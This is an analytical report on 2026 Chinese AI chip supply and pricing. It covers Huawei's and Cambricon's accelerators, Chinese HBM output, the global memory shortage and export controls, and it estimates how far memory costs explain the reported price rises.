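The estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM depends on how fast CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year and that a chip is finished five months after its wafer is started. Chips completed in 2026 therefore come from wafers started by July, before most of the growth. Together, these two assumptions cut the estimate by three quarters.

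Epoch AI also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and that Huawei gets all of XMC's output and 75% of CXMT's. If Huawei got only half of CXMT's HBM, the estimate would fall from 240,000 chips to about 170,000. It would fall to 160,000 if all the chips were the 144 GB version, which needs one and a half times as much memory.

A bigger problem is that CXMT may not have expanded on schedule. It had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not yet placed orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (2026). As late as 25 November, Downing wrote that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume. If most of the wafers Epoch AI counts for the first half of the year went into samples and tests, the estimate of 240,000 is much too high.

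The smuggling estimate has the least direct evidence. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly smuggle HBM to China. It treated their revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converted it to memory at $15 per GB, and assigned 80% to Huawei. At $30 per GB, the same revenue would correspond to enough memory for 40,000 chips instead of 80,000. The extra revenue could also have come from legal sales. About 150,000 of the 430,000 910Cs depend on the same method.

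These problems would affect the mix of chips more than the total. Without any 950DTs, Huawei would still make 1.18 million chips by this estimate, but it would have no new chip with fast memory for decode and training, only 910Cs built from a shrinking foreign stock.

### Cambricon's 590 and 690

Cambricon has no known counterpart to the 950PR, so its newest chip, the 690, depends entirely on HBM. Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* (2026) summarises a Guohai Securities research note on the chip from 11 August 2026. According to Guohai, the 690 combines two logic dies with 196 GB of HBM3 and performs more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations a second (700 TFLOPS). That would make it about 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as the 950DT, which reaches 425 TFLOPS per chip based on Huawei's server figures.

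The 196 GB figure may be a mistake for 192 GB, since eight 24 GB stacks total 192 GB and no common stack size adds up to 196 GB. Eight stacks would be twice as many as the 950DT carries.

In September the 590 was still Cambricon's flagship, and the company had not formally launched the 690. Guohai wrote that Cambricon had been mass-producing the 690 since early 2026. If so, it would have needed HBM3 when CXMT had not begun mass production, and the stacks that Chinese companies bought in late 2024 were mostly the older HBM2E. Cambricon would then either have found foreign HBM3 elsewhere or made few complete chips in those months.

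Cambricon will also have to compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's model allocates only a quarter of CXMT's 2026 output to chip designers other than Huawei, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. In the model, their combined share rises to 30% in 2027 and 35% in 2028.

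## The world memory shortage and Chinese demand for chips, January to August 2026

Huawei and Cambricon were looking for memory during a worldwide shortage. Worldwide DRAM revenue reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

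The shortage also affected companies that US rules kept from buying HBM openly. Huawei's 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, for which Huawei competes with phone makers. Smuggled HBM comes from the same factories as everyone else's. A Chinese memory maker that could sell ordinary DRAM at record prices had less reason to hurry into HBM, which is harder to make.

### Why memory ran short

Most of the new demand came from data centres. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, forecast that capital spending by the major cloud companies would grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, and DRAM would together take 47% of this spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

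If the cloud companies' spending in 2025 is set at 100, the forecast is 198 for 2026, including 93 for memory, and 297 for 2027, including 202 for memory. Spending on everything else, including buildings and processors, would fall from 105 to 95, so memory would account for the whole increase in 2027. Much of the growth in memory spending comes from higher prices, so the amount of memory the companies get would grow less than their spending on it.

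In its December 2025 *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron forecast that the HBM market would grow from $35 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. It had already signed contracts to sell all of its HBM for 2026. By March 2026 the shortage had spread well beyond HBM. Micron reported in its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) that a lack of DRAM and NAND was limiting sales of both AI servers and ordinary ones. Ordinary servers were in demand partly because AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software, create work for them too.

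HBM worsens the shortage of other memory because it uses more wafer capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. Micron says it uses more than three times as much, according to a June research note from S&P Global (2026).

If a manufacturer with 100 wafers of ordinary DRAM moves ten of them to HBM, its supply of ordinary DRAM falls by 10%. At a ratio of three, the ten HBM wafers produce as many gigabytes as 3.3 ordinary ones, so its total supply of memory falls by almost 7%. In October 2025, SK Hynix told investors that the priority given to HBM was limiting the supply of general-purpose memory. It had by then sold nearly all its capacity for 2026, including ordinary DRAM and NAND, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

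Samsung expects each gigabyte of HBM to displace even more ordinary DRAM in the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, because they will have larger dies and many more metal layers (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*).

Manufacturers used to get much of their growth in output from shrinking memory cells, which puts more gigabytes on each wafer. Shrinking now brings smaller gains, so they need more wafers and therefore more factory space. On 24 June 2026 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that growth in supply depended on large new factories, which take a long time to build. He listed permits, energy supply and a shortage of skilled construction workers among the causes of delay.

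In October, Samsung said it expected the industry to invest much more in 2027, but that little of the money would add to output in 2028 because of the time it takes to build a factory and start producing wafers. Micron, for example, planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second, with most of the increase going into buildings rather than machines.

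### How long the manufacturers expect it to last

Mehrotra said in June that tight conditions would "persist beyond calendar 2027". He expected supply to improve gradually in 2028 but could not tell when it would catch up with demand, according to Constellation Research's *Micron's Q3 surges, outlook raised for Q4*. On a second call, on 30 September, he predicted that supply would be much tighter in the 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026).

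The two South Korean manufacturers gave their latest forecasts at the end of October. Samsung expected the shortage to continue in 2028. SK Hynix expected it to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). SK Hynix told investors that customers wanted more than twice as much memory as it could supply and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, including deals still under negotiation (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

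These companies profit when customers believe that memory will stay scarce. Customers who fear a shortage may also order more than they need, or order the same memory from several suppliers, so a demand figure like "twice the supply" can shrink quickly when the market weakens. But customers have backed many of the orders with money. By the end of September, Micron had signed 26 long-term agreements worth about $150 billion in future sales, and the customers had committed $32 billion in advance, mostly as cash deposits.

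Micron's agreements usually run for five years and require customers to pay for the agreed volume even if they don't take delivery. The largest agreements also set a minimum and a maximum price. For existing products, the maximum is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of September, customers had committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output.

SK Hynix has similar agreements with 14 large customers that cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Samsung had signed ten and was negotiating ten more. It wanted such agreements to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity in 2030.

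Other buyers have to compete for the remainder. Price ceilings make this harder because they protect the largest customers from later increases, which the other buyers must then absorb. TrendForce saw this in server memory in the fourth quarter of 2026, when price bands in long-term contracts kept some sellers' prices from rising as much as the market average (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

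The difference between large and small buyers may also explain why two forecasts of DRAM supply seem to conflict. Samsung expected to ship 15% to 20% more DRAM in the fourth quarter. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. Such a large fall in total output would be hard to reconcile with Samsung's forecast, so the sources probably meant the memory left for buyers without long-term agreements.

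HBM was even harder to get than ordinary DRAM. By October, Samsung had sold all its 2027 HBM at its target prices and was still receiving requests for more, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). Micron had also contracted most of its 2027 supply. Chinese chipmakers would therefore have struggled to buy much HBM before 2028 even if the US had lifted its controls on it that autumn.

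Western accelerator makers were also stretching their HBM supplies. SK Hynix confirmed that some customers were moving from twelve-layer stacks to eight-layer ones, and said they wanted more stacks from the same amount of memory so they could build more accelerators. Media reports named Nvidia as one of these customers. This makes Huawei's 96 GB version of the 950DT, which probably also has eight-layer stacks, look less unusual.

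### How far prices rose

Large customers buy memory at contract prices, traditionally negotiated every quarter, while spot prices apply to single purchases for immediate delivery. Spot prices react faster and can move much further, but cover a smaller part of the market. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts below are for contract prices.

TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise by 13% to 18% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechNews 科技新報's *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). Samsung's average DRAM price then rose by 20%, according to 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能全售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应紧张* (2026). The two measures are not quite the same, since Samsung's average also rises when it sells a larger share of expensive products. For the fourth quarter, TrendForce forecast a rise of 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4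 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Phone memory prices had their steepest rise earlier, increasing by more than 80% in the second quarter alone, according to Counterpoint price tracking cited in Yicai Global's *Huawei, Honor, Other Chinese Smartphone Makers Hike Prices by Up to 20%* (2026).

| Memory | Period | Price change | Type of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DRAM | Year to Q3 2026 | To about 4.5 times the earlier level | Calculated from revenue and shipments | TechRadar |
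| Phone memory | Q2 2026 | Up more than 80% | Price tracking | Yicai Global |
| All DRAM | Q3 2026 | Up 13–18% | Contract, forecast | TechNews 科技新報 |
| Samsung's DRAM | Q3 2026 | Up 20% | Average of actual sales | 凤凰网 |
| Ordinary DRAM | Q4 2026 | Up 10–15% | Contract, forecast | Evertiq |

China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) cited a much larger figure from TrendForce, a five- to sevenfold increase in memory prices since the start of 2025. The article did not specify whether these were contract or spot prices, or which kinds of memory the figure covered.

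Counterpoint's figures make the lower end of the range, a fivefold rise since early 2025, quite believable. If the average DRAM price was 4.5 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, a fivefold rise requires only another 11% in the first months of 2025, and a sevenfold rise about 55%. The average also includes HBM and memory sold under older contracts, which probably rose less, so some ordinary DRAM must have risen to more than 4.5 times its earlier price. The range is therefore reasonable for ordinary DRAM but not for HBM.

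Manufacturers tend to agree HBM prices a year ahead, so these prices moved differently from those of ordinary DRAM. Micron had contracted its 2026 HBM supply by December 2025, before ordinary DRAM prices rose steeply in 2026, so ordinary DRAM became the more profitable product. Mehrotra said in September that Micron's HBM prices for 2027 were sharply higher than a year earlier, and that this narrowed the gap in gross margin between the two products.

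If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for at least three times as much to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and for more than that to cover the cost of stacking. So when ordinary DRAM became more expensive, HBM prices had to catch up, or manufacturers would have earned more by making ordinary DRAM.

TrendForce gave a 2027 price range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At eight gigabits per gigabyte, this is $24 to $44 per GB, or about $860 to $1,580 for a 36 GB stack. These prices are for customers who can buy from the manufacturers, and Chinese buyers on the grey market paid different prices.

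The same forecast shows ordinary DRAM prices rising more slowly during 2027, by 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the last two. These increases compound to between 8% and 31% over the year. Counterpoint expected prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Neither forecast shows prices returning to their 2025 level.

The manufacturers' profits suggest that scarcity, more than rising production costs, drove the price increases. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter that ended on 3 September, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), meaning that production cost about $13 for every $100 of memory it sold. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter.

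### Phone prices in China

On 1 September 2026, the shortage led several manufacturers to raise the prices of phones already on sale in China. Huawei's online shop added 800 yuan (about $119) to the price of every version of the Mate 80, an increase of 11% to 17%, according to Yicai Global. China Daily put the largest increase in the series at 1,000 yuan. Honor raised the prices of the two versions of its cheaper Power 2 by 500 and 600 yuan, or about 19% and 20%. Xiaomi added 300 yuan to the prices of two models, its second increase in a month.

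A Huawei customer service representative blamed changes in the market prices of key materials. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, had warned on 5 August that manufacturers could lose money if they kept selling phones at the old prices (Wang, 2026, *Huawei's Richard Yu warns of smartphone price hikes as memory costs soar*). Memory costs had risen, and Qualcomm, the American company that makes processors for many Android phones, had planned its own price increase for the same day.

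Huawei gave no public explanation for raising its AI chip prices, but its explanation for raising phone prices shows that higher memory costs were reaching it by the summer and that it was willing to pass them on to customers. Phones use LPDDR and NAND, however, so the phone price rises are not evidence of what Huawei paid for HBM.

### Chinese buyers and Nvidia

Chinese companies wanted more AI chips in 2026, and their government was steering them towards Chinese ones. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters' sources described a broader rule that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. The sources said projects less than 30% complete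 had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

The US licensing policy of January 2026 made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, but not its newer Blackwell chips. The policy's limits are a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 TB/s. The H200 is below both. It performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of about 15,800, and its memory bandwidth is 4.8 TB/s. The B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both limits, with a total processing performance of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

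The H200 would have been attractive to Chinese buyers. It has about twice the 8-bit speed that Huawei announced for the 950DT, 20% more memory bandwidth and nearly the same amount of memory. It also comes with its HBM installed, so each one that reached China would have added computing power without using any of the country's scarce memory.

Sales needed approval from both governments. Reuters reported in late January 2026 that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s, mostly for three large internet companies. A month later, Nvidia told investors that the US had approved only small amounts for Chinese customers. The company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. The new policy therefore did little to meet Chinese demand for at least the first two months of the year.

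The large buyers had already planned heavy spending on AI. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan for 2026, including about 85 billion for AI processors. Tencent spent less than planned in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips.

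Orders for Chinese chips grew during 2026. In June, Reuters reported that Iluvatar CoreX expected to deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance that year, mainly to run its chatbot Doubao. According to Wallstreetcn, the number had risen to 100,000 by September, and Iluvatar CoreX was giving ByteDance some of the GPUs it had meant to use itself.

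## The new prices reported in September 2026

By early September 2026, memory was scarce and Chinese buyers were short of chips. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, depending on contract terms, according to sources cited by Reuters.

| Chip | Earlier price (yuan) | September price (yuan) | Increase | Type of price | Sources |
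|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 950DT | About 167,000–208,000 in July (calculated) | Above 250,000 | 20–50% in two months | Indicated | Two |
| Cambricon 690 | Not given | Not given | 20–30% in two months | Indicated | Two |
| Huawei 950PR | About 60,000 in January | Above 80,000 | About 30% since January | Chip on sale | Two |
| Huawei 910C | About 90,000 in January | Above 110,000 | About 22% since January (calculated) | Chip on sale | Two |
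| MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX chips | Not given | Not given | "Similar" | Not specified | Number not given |

### Quotes and sale prices

Reuters did not give the earlier quotes for the 950DT, but they can be calculated from the increases. If 250,000 yuan is 50% more than a customer's July quote, that quote was about 167,000 yuan (250,000 ÷ 1.5). If it is 20% more, the quote was about 208,000 yuan (250,000 ÷ 1.2). At the exchange rate Reuters used, the range is about $24,800 to $31,000.

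The calculation assumes that customers had different quotes in July and roughly the same one in September. Reuters' wording also allows for the same July quote and different September ones. If every customer had a July quote of 208,000 yuan, increases of 20% to 50% would produce September quotes of 250,000 to 312,000 yuan. Reuters also doesn't make clear whether the price is for the 96 GB or the 144 GB version of the card.

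Huawei had not yet put the 950DT on general sale, so these were indicated prices, which a seller quotes before signing a contract. Large customers may negotiate a lower price. A supplier may not know its costs when it first quotes a price for an unreleased chip, so part of the increase may be Huawei correcting a July quote that was too low. The same applies to the Cambricon 690.

The prices of the 950PR and the 910C are better evidence of what buyers were paying, because Huawei was already selling both chips. They rose by about 33% and 22% respectively in roughly eight months, an average of 3.7% and 2.5% a month, while the 950DT quotes rose by 10% to 22% a month. But the sources gave prices for only two dates, so most of the increase for the older chips may also have come in the summer.

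The widely repeated figure of a 20% to 50% price rise in two months therefore comes from price quotes for the 950DT. Reuters' sources gave no two-month figure for any chip that Huawei or Cambricon already had on general sale.

### How good the evidence is

Two of Reuters' three sources gave each of the figures for Huawei and Cambricon. The sources stayed unnamed because the pricing discussions were not public. The claim about MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX is the weakest because it does not include the products, the amounts or the number of sources.

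Reuters did not disclose whether its two sources worked for buyers, chipmakers or distributors, and a distributor with cards in stock would benefit from reports of rising prices. Two sources may well be enough to support the reported prices if both saw Huawei's quotes themselves. Chinese coverage such as Wallstreetcn's repeated Reuters' figures without independently confirming them.

None of the four companies answered Reuters. Cambricon replied to the 21st Century Business Herald, warning investors not to believe market rumours and saying it could not judge how its prices would develop. The reply came close to denying the reported price rises, but Cambricon could truthfully have said this even if its sales staff had been quoting customers higher prices.

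Bloomberg reported a larger increase. Its sources said that Huawei had raised the price of its most powerful AI accelerator by about 60% over the summer, according to *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*, a summary on a Ukrainian website. AInauten's *Huawei Lifted Prices for Its Best AI Chip By 60% This Summer* includes what appears to be the opening of Bloomberg's article, which says that Huawei had notified some clients of the increase and links it to demand. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of memory.

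Both reports can be true, because Bloomberg's covers a longer period. If 250,000 yuan was 60% more than the price three months earlier, the earlier price was about 156,000 yuan. It would then have risen by 7% to 33% in the first month, to between 167,000 and 208,000 yuan, and by another 20% to 50% over the next two months. The two outlets may also have heard about different contracts.

Bloomberg's report makes it more likely that the increase is real, especially because Huawei reportedly notified clients, which suggests a general decision by the company. The confirmation would be stronger if it were clear that Bloomberg and Reuters had spoken to different people.

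### Value for money compared with Nvidia

Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000 when it compared the chip with Nvidia's B300, for which it assumed $40,000. At these prices, both chips provided 0.20 GB/s of memory bandwidth per dollar, the measure that matters most for decode. The 950DT delivers 4,000 GB/s and the B300 8,000 GB/s. The B300 was already well ahead in 4-bit arithmetic, with 13,500 trillion operations a second (TFLOPS) compared with 2,000 for the 950DT.

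| Chip and price | Bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) | 4-bit arithmetic per dollar (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 950DT at $20,000, as Epoch AI assumed | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 950DT at $24,800–31,000, the July quotes | 0.13–0.16 | 0.06–0.08 |
| 950DT at $37,255, the September quote | 0.11 | 0.05 |

At the September quote, the 950DT provides just over half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300, and less than a sixth as much arithmetic. The two chips probably never offered equal bandwidth per dollar at the prices Huawei quoted, because even the lowest July quote was higher than the price Epoch AI assumed. At $37,255, the 950DT would match the B300's bandwidth per dollar only if the B300 cost about $74,500.

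Nvidia's newest chips may well cost more than that in China. The B300's bandwidth is above the limit for case-by-case US export licences, so a Chinese company has little chance of buying one legally. The brokerage Bernstein found that the GB200, from the same Blackwell family, costs three times as much in China as in the United States, according to 快科技's *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (2026). If the same markup applied to the B300, it would cost $120,000 and provide 0.07 GB/s and 0.11 TFLOPS per dollar. The 950DT would then provide more bandwidth per dollar than the B300, but still only about half as many TFLOPS per dollar.

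The 950DT also costs more per unit of bandwidth than Huawei's older 910C. At the September quote, it provides 16 GB/s per 1,000 yuan, while a 910C at 110,000 yuan provides 29 and the 950PR, as sold on the Atlas 350 card, provides about 18. Both 950 chips can make up for this when running models that work well at 4 bits.

Operators care more about what a card earns than about its rated speed. On 1 December 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the 950DT, and figures from live use. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that each card earned 117.9 yuan an hour at 80% load, compared with 318.1 yuan for an unnamed competitor's card. The software's hardware requirements suggest that the competitor's card was Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

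The 950DT thus earned 37% as much as the B200. Its specifications give it half the B200's bandwidth and about 22% of its speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so 37% is plausible for work that depends on both. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's more mature software to widen the gap in practice. This result shows little sign of that, but DeepSeek had tuned its code for Huawei's chip, and companies that can put less engineering work into tuning may get worse results.

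In *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, 大G看科技 (2026) points out that the 950DT is better value than its Nvidia competitor if its total cost is less than 37.1% of the competitor's. At the September quote, and counting only the cards, this requires the Nvidia card to cost more than about $100,000, which is plausible at Chinese prices but not at American ones. 大G看科技 also notes that DeepSeek's observations covered only two hours and one model, and that the 80% load was an assumption.

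Using DeepSeek's figures and Chinese purchase prices, Bernstein estimated that Huawei's system would pay for itself in 11.4 months and Nvidia's in 18.1 months, according to 鉅亨網's *#昇騰950DT 新聞*. 快科技 comments that Nvidia's GB200 would still be cheaper to use if it did not cost so much more in China.

Bernstein's payback estimate is little help in working out the price of a 950DT card. Bernstein assumed 60% utilisation, compared with DeepSeek's 80%. If earnings fall in proportion, a card would bring in about 740,000 yuan over the 11.4-month payback period, nearly three times Huawei's September quote. Bernstein must therefore have counted large costs besides the card, such as servers, networking and electricity, or used a much higher card price.

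### Sales and prices up to December 2026

Customers were using the 950DT by the fourth quarter of 2026, as Huawei had planned, and some had access earlier. In September, Huawei and the Shanghai branch of China Telecom started a cluster with room for 1,024 of the cards, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Another cluster began operating in the southern city of Shantou in mid-November. It serves customers abroad, who send their data to China and get model output back.

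The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan. At the September quote, that would buy at most 4,000 cards, and fewer after paying for the building and other equipment.

Huawei's announcements make early use of the 950 chip look larger than it was. The more than 1,000 large linked systems that Huawei had deployed by September used the older 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Systems with the 950 were only starting to enter commercial use. According to 鲍, Huawei had shown a working 950 system with 1,024 chips in July, and the full version, with 8,192, was due in the fourth quarter.

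Evidence of regular commercial use was stronger by the end of the year. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China on 30 November, the date it had set in September, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reported that DeepSeek said its Ascend platform was already handling large-scale traffic from V4.1 Flash users. 鉅亨網 reported that by early December five Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had adapted their main models to the 950DT.

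The 950DT therefore reached cloud customers and buyers of large systems on schedule. It is less clear whether smaller companies could buy individual cards, or how many cards Huawei had delivered.

It is also unclear what the largest customers paid. ServerNews cites a Bloomberg report from September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of the chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. At 250,000 yuan each, 160,000 chips would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion. A 10% discount would save DeepSeek 4 billion yuan, so it had good reason to negotiate.

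No newer price for the card appears to have been published by early December, but 中财网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (2026) lists monthly rents of 90,000 yuan for a complete 950DT machine and 335,000 yuan for a B200 machine. If the Huawei machine has eight cards, like the Atlas 650E, the rent is 11,250 yuan per card, and about 22 months' rent would equal the September quote for the card alone. These rental figures may be unreliable, because the same article misreports the 117.9 yuan that DeepSeek earned per card as a cost.

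Huawei may find it harder to keep the 950DT's price this high once the chip's successor, the 960DT, arrives. In September, Huawei moved the 960DT's launch forward by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027. If Huawei can get enough memory to deliver the new chip in quantity, customers who can wait a few months for the faster chip have a reason to delay buying the 950DT or to ask for a lower price.

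## How far memory costs explain the price rises

Reuters' sources blamed the price rises on Chinese chipmakers buying more of their HBM on the grey market, where they typically paid several times what buyers in other countries did. Memory makes up a large share of an accelerator's production cost, so the extra expense raised the price of finished cards. Reuters gave no figure for this share, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the price rises.

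### The pass-through calculation

Suppose that a chipmaker's profit per card and its other costs stay the same, so that the card's price rises by exactly as much as its memory cost. Then:

Percentage rise in card price = memory's share of the old price × percentage rise in memory cost

If memory made up 20% of the old price, doubling its cost would add 20% to the price. To account for a 50% price rise on its own, memory would have to cost three and a half times as much as before.

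| Memory's share of the old price | Memory cost needed for a 20% price rise | Memory cost needed for a 50% price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 times the old cost | 6 times |
| 20% | 2 times | 3.5 times |
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 40% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |

Memory's share of the production cost is larger than its share of the price, because the price also includes the chipmaker's profit. Cambricon's gross margin was 54.81% in the last quarter of 2025, according to the 华泰证券 brokerage note *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026), so its production costs were about 45 yuan for every 100 yuan of sales. If memory were 20 of those 45 yuan, it would be 20% of the price but 44% of the production cost.

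If a chipmaker sets prices by adding a fixed percentage to its costs, each extra yuan of memory cost would add 2.2 yuan to the price at Cambricon's margin. With memory at 20% of the old price, memory costs would have to rise by only 45% to produce a 20% price rise, and by 113% to produce a 50% price rise. But the chipmaker would also earn more on every card, so it would be doing more than passing on its costs.

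### Memory costs in the 950DT

A chip broker in Shenzhen told the technology news site The Information that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 on China's grey market, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Stan relayed the price in early November 2026. At that price, four units, one for each stack in a 950DT, would cost $16,000, or 43% of Huawei's September quote of $37,255.

The quote for the card had risen by between about $6,200 and $12,400 since July. If a unit of HBM3E cost $500 in November 2025, the memory for one card became $14,000 more expensive over the following year, which is more than enough to explain the increase.

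But the card's price rose in only two months. For memory to explain the whole increase, the price of each stack would have had to rise by $1,550 to $3,100 between July and September. If the broker's price grew at a steady monthly rate from $500 to $4,000, it was about $2,000 in early July and $2,800 in early September. The four stacks would then have added about $3,300 to the cost of a card, which is about half of the smallest increase in the card's price and a quarter of the largest. Starting from $300 or $800 instead of $500 makes little difference.

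Memory costs could explain more of the price rises if memory prices rose mostly during the summer, or if Huawei set its card prices as a percentage markup on cost. At Cambricon's late-2025 margin, $3,300 of extra memory cost would add about $7,300 to a card's price, enough to account for all of the smallest increase and about 60% of the largest.

The result depends most on what Huawei paid for memory. The table shows the cost of the four 24 GB stacks in the 96 GB version of the card at different prices.

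| Assumed memory price | Cost per card | Share of the September quote |
|---|---|---|
| $15 per GB, Epoch AI's assumption for smuggled HBM | $1,440 | 4% |
| $24–44 per GB, TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027 | $2,300–4,200 | 6–11% |
| $2,800 per stack, the September price if the increase was steady | $11,300 | 30% |
| $4,000 per stack, the broker's price in November | $16,000 | 43% |

At the two lower memory prices, all the memory in a card costs less than $6,200, and the card's price rose by at least that much. If Huawei kept its profit per card fixed, an increase in memory prices to either level could not fully explain the rise. The explanation from Reuters' sources therefore works for the 950DT only if Huawei paid close to grey-market prices for much of its memory.

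The broker's price is weak evidence of this. It comes from one unnamed person, two months after the card quotes, and a broker may benefit from making the market look expensive. The unit's capacity is also unknown. A 24 GB stack would have cost $167 per GB, about four to seven times TrendForce's range for HBM4, which fits the "several times" that Reuters' sources described. A 36 GB stack would have cost $111 per GB.

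The 950DT may also contain Chinese-made HBM. Its memory cost would then depend on Huawei's contract with its supplier and on how many faulty stacks the supplier throws away.

Cambricon's accounts give another reason to doubt that Huawei paid $4,000 per stack in September. If Huawei earned the same gross margin as Cambricon, a 950DT would cost about $15,000 to $17,000 to produce, including the logic dies, packaging and board. At $4,000 per stack, the memory alone would cost $16,000, leaving at most about $1,000 for the other parts. Either Huawei had a much lower margin than Cambricon, or it paid less than the broker's price.

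### Huawei's older chips

Huawei's 910C and 950PR also became more expensive in 2026, and HBM prices explain these increases less well.

In Epoch AI's model, the 910Cs made in 2026 use stockpiled Samsung memory. Huawei had probably paid for this memory long before the price rises, so higher HBM prices would not have made these chips more expensive to produce.

Huawei may still have had a reason to charge more for these chips. A company that owns scarce parts can base its prices on what those parts would cost to replace, even if it bought them for less. It then keeps the difference as profit, whereas if Huawei were passing on higher memory costs, the extra money would go to its suppliers. Other costs, such as packaging, may also have risen.

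The 950PR probably contains no HBM, so any memory costs behind its price increase of about $3,000 would have to come from ordinary DRAM. The chip has 112 GB of memory as sold on the Atlas 350. If profit per card stayed fixed, DRAM prices would have had to rise by about $27 per gigabyte to explain the whole increase.

Ordinary DRAM probably did not rise by that much. To bring in the same revenue per wafer as HBM4, it would have to sell for $8 to $15 per GB, about a third of TrendForce's price range for HBM4. The actual price may have been higher, because manufacturers were earning better margins on ordinary DRAM than on HBM. But even at $25 per GB, the chip's entire memory would cost $2,800, slightly less than the increase in the chip's price.

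If Huawei priced the 950PR at Cambricon's percentage margin, a $12 per GB increase in memory costs would be enough to explain the card's price rise. Such an increase is more plausible in a year when phone memory prices rose by more than 80% in one quarter. A custom memory made for Huawei by a single supplier could also cost more than standard DRAM. The 950PR's price rise is therefore compatible with higher memory costs, but probably only if Huawei either also raised its profit per card or paid an unusually high price for its memory.

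### What Cambricon's margin shows

The other explanation is that buyers wanted more cards than the chipmakers could supply, which would have let the chipmakers raise prices regardless of what the cards cost to make. Bloomberg's sources linked Huawei's price rise to demand. Customers could probably afford it, judging by DeepSeek's December figures. At 117.9 yuan an hour, a 950DT earns back its September price in about three months, before electricity and other costs.

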